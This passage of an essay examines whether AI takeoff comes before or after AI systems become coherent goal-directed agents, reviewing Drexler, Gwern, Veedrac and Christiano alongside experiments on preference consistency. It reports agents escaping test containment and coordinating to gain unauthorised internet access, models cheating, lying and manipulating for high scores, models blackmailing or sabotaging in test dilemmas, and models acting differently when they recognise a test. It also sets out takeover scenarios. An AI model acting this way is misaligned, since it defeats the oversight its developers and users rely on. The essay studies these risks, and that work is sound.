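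In the cited estimates by Ho and Whitfill, r is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last lies entirely above 1, so in the other two subfields the data are compatible with progress that slows after full automation.

Taken at face value, the central estimates imply a very fast takeoff. They average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of A would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine would take about 17 months in total, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

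An average λ of 1.40 is a reason for caution because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double progress, whereas duplicated effort should keep λ at or below 1, as in Ord's version. Rapid growth in computing power over the period the data cover may partly explain the high value. Chan and colleagues note that some gains attributed to software research may have depended on larger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including those could raise r. Economists have tested equations like this one only against growth of a few per cent a year.

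Even if r is above 1, a shortage of computing power for testing new ideas could hold progress back. The limited data suggest that software advances alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether they have to, since researchers can sometimes predict how a large model will behave from very small ones. Training data may also run short. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028, but models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. AI research has some of the same advantage, because an AI system can make a change and quickly see whether it helped, whereas experiments in biology are often slower and more expensive.

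Training runs are the most serious delay. In the calculation above, the ninth doubling takes about 15 days, while a leading model's training run can now last three months or more. To keep that pace, developers would have to train much faster, keep improving the same model after its main training, or gain several doublings from each new model. Chan and colleagues think there is still a coherent route to an explosion, though they have no direct evidence on how much time-consuming processes would slow it.

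Tasks that are hard to automate could also limit the speed of takeoff, and incoherence might create such a task. If AI systems can write and test code but cannot keep a research programme on course for a year, people have to do that part, and the whole programme can move only as fast as they do it. A related problem affects Chan and colleagues' estimate that one leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. They divide the amount of text the developer's computers can generate in a day by the amount a model produces on a task that would take a person a working day. This calculation estimates how much AI labour there would be, but not how much of it would combine into coherent work.

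### How much incoherence an explosion could absorb

An extension of the worked example shows the effect of wasted labour. Suppose, for illustration, that only a fraction q of AI labour is useful and the rest goes into runs that drift from their task or undo one another's work. With λ at 1, A then grows at a rate of q × A^1.5.

If q is fixed at 0.5, growth takes twice as long. A reaches 4 at time 2 and 100 at time 3.6, and becomes unbounded at time 4. The curve keeps its shape because halving useful labour has the same effect as halving the computing power. Even a q of 0.01 would only stretch the curve in time by a factor of 100.

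The result changes if q falls as A rises. If q equals A^(−0.5), the rate of growth is A^(−0.5) × A^1.5, which equals A, so growth is exponential. In that case, only a tenth of the labour is useful by the time efficiency has risen a hundredfold. If q falls more slowly, as A^(−0.25), the exponent is 1.25 and growth is still explosive.

| Useful share of AI labour (q) | A reaches 4 | A reaches 100 | A becomes unbounded |
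|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | time 1 | time 1.8 | time 2 |
| 0.5 | time 2 | time 3.6 | time 4 |
| A^(−0.25) | time 1.2 | time 2.7 | time 4 |
| A^(−0.5) | time 1.4 | time 4.6 | never |

Systems can therefore waste most of their effort and still drive a fast takeoff, provided that the waste does not grow too quickly with their capability. How quickly it grows depends largely on how well developers can check the work. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never notices a mistake completes about 37 per cent of projects with 100 steps and almost none with 1,000. If later advances need longer runs of steps without an error, q will fall. If tests catch each mistake soon after it happens, the agent loses only a few steps per mistake, and q may hardly change.

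Measuring how incoherent an AI's errors are would not be enough to determine q. Scattered errors do little harm when a test catches them or when other runs outvote the faulty one. An error that every copy repeats counts as coherent by that measure, and it could mislead a whole laboratory.

### Drexler's AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes in detail how a takeoff without a unified agent might work. In this scenario, called comprehensive AI services, AI consists of many systems that each perform tasks for a person or another program, with limited time and resources. Drexler's standard example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human motives, but its task is to turn one text into another, which doesn't require it to plan beyond that text.

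Drexler's case for rapid progress starts from the premise that AI will eventually be able to automate any human task, including the tasks involved in developing AI. These include inventing training algorithms, devising benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and none of them requires competence at everything. Drexler (2018), in a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, pointed out that automated searches were already producing neural networks that outperformed human-designed ones. As AI takes over more of this work, developers build each advance into the tools they use to make the next one. The technology as a whole improves recursively, even if no individual system changes after its release.

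Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operations. One AI service interprets the request and clarifies anything unclear with the hospital, and another suggests designs. Others build the scheduler, test it and look for flaws, and later upgrade it with data from every hospital that uses it. The finished scheduler contains none of the services that built it. According to Drexler, a collection of services that can build any new service people ask for already has the generality that others expect from a single artificial general intelligence.

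Human oversight need not slow this process much. Basic research produces algorithms and training methods, which don't directly affect the world until someone uses them in an application, so this research could run quickly with little supervision. People would give most of their attention to the applications. Drexler does not count finding out what the client wants as a delay, because it is already part of building an application.

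In a system made up of many services, each service could have consistent preferences and be close to an ideal agent within its own narrow task, but the whole would still not be a unified agent with a single goal. A program that acts once and stops trivially satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions because it has no chance to contradict itself. But there is no standard way to combine the utility functions of many agents into one. Developers would also want some services to work against each other, such as one that proposes designs and another that attacks them.

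Drexler claims that superintelligent services would come before powerful agents, so those agents would appear in a world that could already use such services to defend itself. Services that can build anything can also build a self-modifying agent with its own goals, and Drexler thinks somebody probably will build one unless others actively prevent it. A group of services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

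Drexler had imagined specialised systems, but by 2023 a single large language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. Looking back that year, he still thought the services model fitted reality quite well. Developers were adapting general models to particular jobs with further training and prompts, and using language models to produce training data for other language models, neither of which required a system that modified itself.

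The new models did weaken Drexler's argument that packing every ability into a single agent would be needlessly complicated. They showed how one system could have very broad abilities, and Drexler now thought that general agents might be easier to build than the 2019 report had suggested. Language models had become intelligent without acquiring goals, yet the right prompt could make one play the part of an AI planning to conquer the world. Drexler concluded that general agents seemed likely to be developed, even though services had reduced the need for them.

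### Competition from agents

Services would also have to stay competitive with agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that they would not, at least if "services" means tools that only supply information while people approve and carry out every action. Gwern expects such tools to be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents trained by reinforcement learning, which act on their own and learn how to learn. Gwern's reason is that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems. For example, choosing the next experiment is an action. A system that runs the experiment and sees the result can learn to choose better, while one that only suggests experiments has to wait for a person to run them.

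*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses more recent models to make a similar case. It argues that AI tends to become more driven as developers train it to be more effective, and that companies are deliberately building agents because users want them. One example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

When asked at the 2018 talk whether agents might be more useful than other systems, Drexler answered that "agents are great" and that the question was what kind of agent and for what scope. A self-driving car is an agent, but its job is to reach a destination. Drexler does not object to reinforcement learning either, since rewards shape a system during training and the finished system need not seek them. Drexler rejects the idea of training one system to be good at everything, because no obvious reward function covers organic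 chemistry, ancient Greek and robots that play tennis. For large strategic decisions, Drexler expects leaders to want options from AI but make the choice themselves, because strategy unfolds slowly enough to allow it and they will not want to give up power.

According to these replies, much of what Gwern says about tools is right, but his objection supports a narrower conclusion. Competition may well favour systems that act, but an agent that does research for a day, hands in its results and stops is still far from a unified agent with a lasting goal. A fast takeoff could run on millions of these short-lived agents.

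Drexler's position is weaker if the assignments keep getting longer, and developers will extend them if longer ones are worth more. Drexler's services were supposed to work without the ability to hold a goal, but an agent that manages a research programme for two years needs much of that ability. Chan and colleagues report a tentative extrapolation in which AI completes research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Such an agent's task would still have an end date, but a long assignment would differ from a lasting goal only in degree. Competition could then make agents coherent across long tasks without unifying them, since rival companies' agents would still be working for different clients.

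### Agent-like behaviour without an agent

Services could also turn into something like an agent without any developer choosing to build one. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the pseudonymous writer Veedrac imagines a very capable language model that relies on specialised tricks and memorised facts. It has no wants, keeps no memory between runs and cannot think coherently for more than about ten seconds. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model replies with a few lines of code.

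The code prompts the model for a list of ideas, has it write a program for each, and runs them all. The code is a simple agent because it has a goal and a routine for pursuing it. The model wrote it because it had learned to give effective answers, such as a program that tries many ideas at once, and not because it wanted to become an agent.

Veedrac then imagines that the user runs the code. One of the many copies of the model proposes a fix for the poor coordination among them. Programs begin to write other programs, and one branch starts to store its results in a shared database. That branch becomes much better organised than the rest and shuts them down. The underlying model is no more intelligent than before, but the structure around it now works toward a single goal. *Tools want to become agents* contains a shorter version of the worry, which is that the best plan for reaching a goal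 makes the best use of the available resources, including the AI doing the planning.

If this is right, a fast takeoff with late coherence may be hard to sustain. Veedrac agrees with Drexler that the source of intelligence need not be an agent. In the story, however, unity appears during the takeoff because a coordinated group of programs gets more done than an uncoordinated one. The self-modification argument requires a system to examine and repair its own preferences, but no system in the story has to do this. The story is only a thought experiment. It assumes that a model that can think for only ten seconds at a time could write programs that survive their own errors, and Veedrac acknowledges that the code might crash.

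Drexler had already answered worries about strong optimization by arguing that optimizing a system for one task usually makes it worse at others, just as a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers. If a task is limited in time and scope, and developers penalize computing use and unwanted side effects, stronger optimization should remove any planning the task does not need, including planning for world domination.

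That answer works better for the model than for the plans it produces. Removing unnecessary abilities from the model might not stop it from writing the paperclip script, because the script is only a few lines long and is part of the assigned task. The harm arises later, when someone runs the code. The user's request had a deadline but set no limit on computing power or side effects, so it did not meet Drexler's conditions. A request that met them would have to weigh everything that might follow from the answer. Drexler suggests using separate models to predict whether people would approve of a plan's results, but this would help only if those models could foresee what a growing tree of programs would do.

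By 2023, Drexler had also qualified the claim about optimization. Cheaper and more capable models increase demand, so people run more copies, and the total effect on the world grows even as each model becomes leaner. Drexler added that AI can evolve quickly, and that competition among AI systems works like natural selection and can bring out agent-like tendencies.

A fast takeoff would make all of this harder to control. Veedrac's user reads the script and decides not to run it, but an automated laboratory would routinely run code written by models, and having a person read every script would delay the research. Developers could let research run with little supervision only if its code could not affect anything outside the laboratory. Chan and colleagues describe how such containment failed in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents security tests to complete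 in isolation from one another, but the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and gained unauthorised internet access.

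## Arguments that coherent agents could appear early in a slow takeoff

In Drexler's account of AI services, capability comes first and lasting goals come later, if at all. The order could be reversed if systems of modest ability had some reason to hold lasting goals. Game-playing programs show that strong coherence is possible in a narrow setting, and it might arise in broader ones in several ways.

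### A precedent in games

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. Given a position, its neural network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the result, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A search routine uses both to explore the most promising lines before it picks a move. After each game AlphaZero plays against itself, training shifts the estimates toward the actual result and the move probabilities toward the moves the search favoured. After about four hours of training, it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6.

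Within a game, AlphaZero comes close to being an expected utility maximizer. It counts a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as -1. Suppose one move gives it a 70 per cent chance of winning and a 30 per cent chance of losing, while another gives it a 35 per cent chance of winning and otherwise a draw. The moves are worth 0.4 and 0.35, so it plays the first. A person who needed only a draw to win the tournament would play the second, but AlphaZero considers only the current game. Its estimates of how to win are imperfect, and more time to search may change its choice of move, but its aim of winning stays the same.

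No general takeoff followed AlphaZero. It could not read a sentence or book a train ticket, so it is a clear case of strong coherence with very little general ability.

AlphaZero is much weaker evidence about general systems, because DeepMind supplied most of the coherence by writing the search routine, giving it the exact rules of each game and defining a score for every finished game. Most of what people want from AI has no agreed score or exact rules. AlphaZero's goal also ends with the game, and it has no reason to acquire more computing power between matches because no move on the board would do that. AlphaZero shows that people can build a coherent optimizer for a narrow task, but it leaves open whether training a general system would produce one.

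### Rewarding results on long tasks

AI companies now train language models partly by scoring the outcome of a whole task, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of alignment training at Anthropic, notes that laboratories have greatly expanded this kind of reinforcement learning and the variety of tasks in it.

Such training selects more strongly against incoherence when tasks are longer. Because mistakes compound, an agent that occasionally loses track of its assignment can still finish most short tasks but will fail most long ones. Fixing this fault would hardly raise the agent's score on short tasks, but would raise it more than almost any other change on the longest ones.

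Long tasks also include more setbacks. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* points out that after each one an agent has to decide whether to persist, try another approach, ask for help, look for a shortcut or give up. To choose well, it must keep track of how things are going relative to its goal.

That goal may end with the task, as it would for the short-lived agents that could drive a fast takeoff. Training can produce a lasting goal only if every task offers the same thing to pursue, and a high score is the obvious candidate. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) describe models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

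This mechanism cannot produce coherence much before an agent is able to do the tasks themselves. If an agent never completes a year-long project, there is no success to reinforce. But the mechanism could produce coherence well before the agent has decisive capability. An agent might learn to manage a small shop for a year and still be useless at designing chips or improving AI.

### What customers pay for

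Companies also have a commercial reason to want coherent agents. A client who assigns a two-week job wants the agent to still be doing that job at the end of the two weeks, and an agent of average ability can do a lot of bookkeeping if it is steady. A slow takeoff gives customers more time to find out which agents stay on task. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* adds that agents increasingly have to work with other agents, and they can plan around each other only if they behave predictably.

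Customers also want an agent to drop the job when they tell it to. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* includes, among the failures the company tests for, agents that bypass an explicit refusal or attack infrastructure outside their authorized task. Such agents are very persistent, but that persistence makes them bad products. Demand therefore favours agents that work steadily on an assignment without becoming attached to it, at least where customers can see the difference. It seems more likely to produce millions of agents that act like dependable employees than agents with purposes of their own.

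### Training for consistency

Developers can also train for coherence directly. Some of this training aims to make a model's usual character more stable, because models that are usually helpful and professional sometimes adopt evil alter egos or amplify a user's delusions, as Anthropic's *assistant axis* describes. Other training rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know an answer. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, this gives the model a more accurate sense of how well it is doing.

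None of these methods requires a model close to decisive capability, so this mechanism has the weakest connection to takeoff speed of those proposed. But a model can be consistent without pursuing any particular goal, for example by giving the same polite answer however the user phrases the question. Consistency training can also strengthen harmful traits as easily as good ones.

Developers have some influence over which values a model adopts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a statement of intended behaviour, then on examples of that behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen first.

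### Merging values into simpler ones

A system might also develop a broad goal by simplifying its existing values. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) is named for the process in which an agent comes to treat its values as special cases of a simpler, broader one, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and ends up caring mainly about total welfare. Such a person may once have valued honesty for its own sake, but now values it only for its results and will lie when that increases total welfare.

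A preference for simplicity makes an agent tend to move toward a single value that covers everything, while what Ngo calls conservatism makes it tend to keep the values it has. People simplify their values more readily in some areas than in others. Few, for example, feel any need to systematize their taste in food.

An early general AI might value curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiling resources, because training had rewarded each of them at some point. Ngo suggests that it could merge these values into a desire for power over the world. Obedience and human morality might merge into something much better, such as doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. Training could merge the values directly, since it tends to favour simple solutions that generalize. Alternatively, the model could reason about how its values fit together, and further training could then entrench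 its conclusions. Ngo does not expect the AI to settle on a desire for high scores. The scores stop when training does, and he thinks an AI would shift toward values that still make sense without them.

One commenter on the essay asks why an agent that values three things would rewrite itself to value a fourth. Even if the fourth summarizes the others, the commenter argues, the agent still cares about the original three and could use the summary as a shortcut, occasionally checking it against them. Ngo replies that values are often poorly defined until something settles how to trade them off. For example, someone who believes in both honesty and loyalty has no procedure for cases where the two conflict. Ngo expects a capable mind to notice that its thinking doesn't make sense and correct it.

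An easier correction, though, is to add an exception that specifies which rule takes priority in that situation. Another commenter compares this to chess experts, whose rules become more detailed and gain more exceptions as they improve. A third replies that chess does have one correct systematization, which is to win the game. DeepMind gave AlphaZero that goal at the start. An AI with a dozen loosely related values has no such goal to converge on, so two copies could end up with different goals, as they could when repairing circular preferences.

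Ngo grants that the idea is very speculative, and he thinks AI may systematize its values less than people do. A human brain is small and learns from relatively little data, so it gains more from simplicity than a large artificial network does. Values can also become narrower. An AI that cared about resources in general might end up caring only about money if money were the only resource in its further training.

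It is also unclear whether the merging would happen early. Ngo thinks unfamiliar situations may trigger it, and compares an AI to a politician who thinks seriously about how to use power only after winning the election. A slow takeoff with wide deployment would put AI in many unfamiliar situations while it was still weak, which favours early coherence. But having decisive power would also be unfamiliar, and an AI that didn't think seriously about how to use power until then would become coherent late, when it could do the most harm.

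### Influence-seekers in a gradual takeoff

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a gradual takeoff in which AI systems with lasting aims spread through the economy before any of them could take control. Machine learning tries out enormous numbers of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. Once policies include a good enough understanding of the world, a policy that seeks influence for its own sake will also score well, because doing good work is a way to gain influence. The score alone therefore cannot distinguish it from a policy that only aims to do the job.

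Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence, while few goals match what its developers intended. Training could therefore often produce influence-seekers even if optimizers are rare among dynamical systems in general. But training changes a policy gradually, so a system may be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano finds this only partly reassuring, because if a system reaches that level with an imperfect grasp of its intended goal, a slightly stronger drive for influence could raise its score as much as a slightly better grasp would.

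For a long time these systems would mostly be useful, providing services, making money for their owners and giving sensible advice so that people consulted them more. There would be occasional failures, such as an automated company that takes the money and disappears. The danger comes when people have automated so much that they could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures, because each influence-seeker would gain more from its position after the breakdown than from continuing to cooperate.

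Coherence appears early in Christiano's scenario because the systems already have lasting aims while people can still shut them down. The systems don't have to form a unified agent. Christiano compares them to organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, which compete with one another as often as they cooperate. A thousand influence-seekers, each with a different goal, could all turn against people at the same moment because the same event had changed their incentives.

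The mechanism does not need a slow takeoff. Christiano wrote that in a fast one, the same basic problems would arise inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. His forecast has since moved toward a faster takeoff. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's estimate that, unless developers slow down, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

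July's attack on Hugging Face, the most striking recent incident, fell some way short of the scenario because the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. Christiano and Wiblin argue, though, that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would.

### How far trained character spreads

AlphaZero trained on the same games it later played in matches, but a general agent will meet situations unlike any in its training. It will have a lasting goal only if what it learned carries over to those situations.

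Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older Claude models, using fictional dilemmas in which the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of them to about 1 per cent.

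Training on about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of conversations in which a person faced a dilemma and the assistant only gave advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, although that training also aimed at harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

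The same study found limits to how unified the trained character was. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which an agent with one settled set of values would not do. Models also reported different beliefs when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought, and the gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the same company, gave a less encouraging general picture. It reported that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues were looking for methods that generalize and highlighted the ones that did. They also report a clear failure in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, after training on dilemmas like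 those in the test, almost stopped blackmailing people but misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

These findings make it hard to believe that training automatically produces a coherent character, though developers can partly create one with effort and the right data. The findings are less relevant to unintended goals. Character training relies on a limited set of examples, whereas outcome-based training rewards high scores in every task, so a desire for high scores has many more opportunities to generalize.

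### Telling a lasting goal from a set of habits

Suppose an agent has run a warehouse cheaply for a year. It may be trying to keep costs down, or it may have learned routines that happen to do so, such as ordering in bulk. Its record in the warehouse fits both explanations. Suppose it then moves to a hospital kitchen with the same instruction to save money. An agent that only has the routine will order in bulk and the food will spoil, while one that is trying to keep costs down, and knows that food spoils, will switch to small deliveries. Observers have to make their prediction before the move, because afterwards they can nearly always find some goal that fits the behaviour.

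An agent that passes this test can pursue an assigned goal in a new setting, but it may drop the goal when the assignment ends. If the goal was to save money, researchers could check by giving the agent a job in which cost doesn't matter, such as making a hospital ward as comfortable as possible within a fixed budget that it is free to spend. If it buys worse beds to save money without being asked to, it has kept the goal. Coherence would have appeared early if most copies of the agent pursued the same unassigned goal across many unrelated jobs while still plainly worse than people at much of the work. Tests of pairwise preferences could not establish this, because a system can rank options consistently and do nothing to bring about the one it ranks first.

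The agent might also behave differently because it recognizes a test. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing them.

An influence-seeker would be harder to detect, because it would save money only when that impressed its examiners. Researchers might have to look inside the model for evidence of its goal. Lindsey describes a growing need for methods that inspect a model's internal activity, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If researchers found the same unstated goal guiding the agent's plans in the warehouse, the kitchen and the ward, they would have evidence of coherence even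 if its behaviour in all three looked like ordinary good work.

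## Experiments on whether more capable models have more consistent preferences

Preference consistency is the easiest kind of coherence to test, because researchers can check whether a model's choices are consistent without knowing what goal, if any, it is pursuing. If more capable models reliably had more consistent preferences, that would support the prediction that powerful AI will come to resemble an expected utility maximizer. The first large study, in 2025, found that consistency rose with capability. A harder test in 2026 did not, although the two results conflict less than they seem to.

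### Forced choices

The standard method is forced choice. Researchers describe two outcomes to a model, such as receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and tell it to answer only "A" or "B". They ask many times and in both orders, since some models favour one letter. In these studies a preference is just a tendency to choose one outcome over another, so researchers don't have to assume that the model wants anything.

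A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so researchers fit a utility with random noise to its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, treat the utility of each outcome as a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

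where Φ(k) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below k.

Suppose outcomes x, y and z have means of 1, 0.4 and −0.2, and each has a variance of 0.5, so the square root in the formula is always 1. The model should choose x over y with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73 per cent, y over z with the same probability, and x over z with probability Φ(1.2), or about 88 per cent. Researchers can fit the utilities to some pairs and test them on the others. If a model usually chose x over y and y over z, the fitted mean of x would be higher than that of z. The model would then fail the test if it usually chose z over x, because the formula gives more than 50 per cent only to the outcome with the higher mean.

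### The rise with scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models on 500 outcomes, ranging from a gift of 10 dollars to an asteroid impact. They ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. More capable models were more decisive and had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since two of the eight ways to settle the three pairs are cyclic. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices also predicted its other choices more accurately as capability rose.

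The larger models were also closer to the textbook maximizer in two other ways. The value they gave to a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average value of its prizes. They also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, as expected from Omohundro's argument about protecting goals, though they were only answering questions about hypothetical futures.

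When models had no firm preference, GPT-4o tended to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B, whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow the model to state it. Averaging over both orders of the options turns such answers into an even split, and utilities fitted to the averages predicted held-out choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging.

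*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between tasks instead of imaginary outcomes. It offered 20 models pairs of questions, mostly from Quora, and each model had to answer the question it picked. Cycles again became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this correlation came from weak models that favoured one position in the pair. Among the 14 models without a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60, and a rank-based version of the test no longer gave a clear result. On a second set of tasks, taken from real occupations, the correlation among the less biased models was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

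Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models because they consider a choice that depends on position incoherent, whatever its cause. If Mazeika and colleagues are right that such choices express indifference, the weaker correlations better reflect how consistency of preferences relates to capability.

### Ladders of graded outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested how a model's choices change when an outcome changes slightly, which a fixed list of outcomes can't show. They used ladders, each made up of seven versions of one outcome that differ in a single respect. A ladder about a recession, for example, might run from a ten-year slump on the lowest rung to a brief dip on the highest. The middle rung of each ladder came from Mazeika and colleagues' list, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the other six. Human reviewers identified ladders that needed revision,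 and GPT-5.5 checked that the rungs had a clear order. After these checks, 100 of the 146 ladders remained.

Ajayi and colleagues then compared every rung with 30 fixed statements, asking about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. Each combination of ladder and statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one per rung. A consistent model's win rate should never fall from one rung to the next, because each rung describes a better version of the same outcome. Win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 pass this monotonicity test, but the curve would fail if the fifth rate were 0.48, since that is lower than the fourth. Each model produced 3,000 curves, and its score is the percentage that passed.

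Opus 4.6 with reasoning on did best, at 80.1 per cent, and the average over 16 model configurations was 59.5 per cent. The models could order the rungs correctly. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 picked the better rung 99 per cent of the time when it compared rungs directly, but only 41.3 per cent of its curves passed. A model could therefore choose the brief recession over the long one, the long one over a third event, and that event over the brief recession.

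The clearest evidence on model size comes from Ajayi and colleagues. They tested three versions of GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, in which the model works through the question before answering. The table shows the share of curves that passed and the share in which a separate statistical test found a reliable trend across the rungs.

| GPT-5.4 version | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Reliable trend, reasoning off | Reliable trend, reasoning on |
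|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Mini scored higher than the larger Standard model in both settings, and Nano with reasoning scored higher than Standard without it. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 60 per cent, slightly more than Standard with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more consistent, but they did not test this.

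Reasoning raised the GPT-5.4 scores by 17 to 33 percentage points, but it raised Opus 4.6's by only about 4 points and lowered GLM-4.5's by about 9.

### How strict the monotonicity test is

A curve fails if it dips even once. With 20 trials, the smallest possible dip is one answer, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.90. A model with that dip still chooses the higher rung over the rival nine times out of ten, so its choices would seldom be circular. Dips that small are probably uncommon, though, because Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer nearly every time, and they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1.

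They also applied looser tests. On average, the best-fitting curve that moved in only one direction accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in win rates. Knowing the rung helped to predict choices outside the fitted data in about 95 per cent of ladders. So the models do respond to improvements, mostly in the right direction, but not dependably enough to keep all seven rungs in order. The most extreme case is a version of GLM-4.5 without any training as an assistant, which showed a reliable trend in 87.4 per cent of curves but passed the strict test in only 10.1 per cent.

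The test is lenient in another respect, because a flat curve passes. A model that picks the rival at every rung gets a perfect score. That is reasonable if the rival is so good that no version of the outcome should beat it, but it lets a model score well by ignoring the rungs. Opus 4.6 had the best score, and its average curves were notably flat. With reasoning on, it also had the lowest share of reliable trends, at 58 per cent.

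In all three versions of GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the share of curves that passed but lowered the share with a reliable trend. Some curves may therefore have passed because they became flatter, not because the model ordered the rungs better. But reasoning also improved the predictions of unseen choices in all three versions, by 2 to 9 points, so flatness is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Preferential gaps, like the one between Thornley's egg and album, could also affect the scores. An agent with such a gap might have no preference between the rival and any of several neighbouring rungs. If it chose at random, its win rate would be around 0.5 on those rungs, and with only 20 trials a rung, chance would usually produce a dip, so the curve would fail. If it always picked the same letter, its win rate would be exactly 0.5 on each of those rungs, with no dip. Forced choice alone cannot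 distinguish this agent from an indifferent one, but a ladder can, because even a small improvement should make an indifferent agent favour the better rung over the rival.

Models did worst on personal freedom and religion, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the moral disagreements in their training text. However, the differences between subjects are based on very little data, since only three of the 100 ladders concern personal freedom and only one concerns religion.

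### How both results can be right

A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes only has to match the choices among those outcomes. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C and A over C. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit perfectly. A researcher then adds A+, an improved version of A, and the model chooses A+ over A but B over A+. No utility function fits all five choices, because the two new ones require B to rank above A, and the model chose A over B. The original fit was correct for the three outcomes it covered but gave no indication that adding a fourth would make the choices inconsistent.

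Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 will often differ greatly in value, which makes it easy to choose between them. A ladder repeatedly compares slightly different outcomes with the same alternative, and a small change in wording may be enough to change the choice.

The two studies also count failures differently. Any two rungs and one comparison statement form a triple, and each curve contains 21 triples. If each triple independently had a 1 per cent chance of failing, about 81 per cent of curves would pass (0.99^21), which is roughly Opus 4.6's score. GPT-5.4 Standard's score of 41.3 per cent would correspond to a failure rate of about 4 per cent per triple. This comparison is rough because the triples in a curve are not independent, but a cycle rate near 1 per cent and a pass rate near 80 per cent are compatible.

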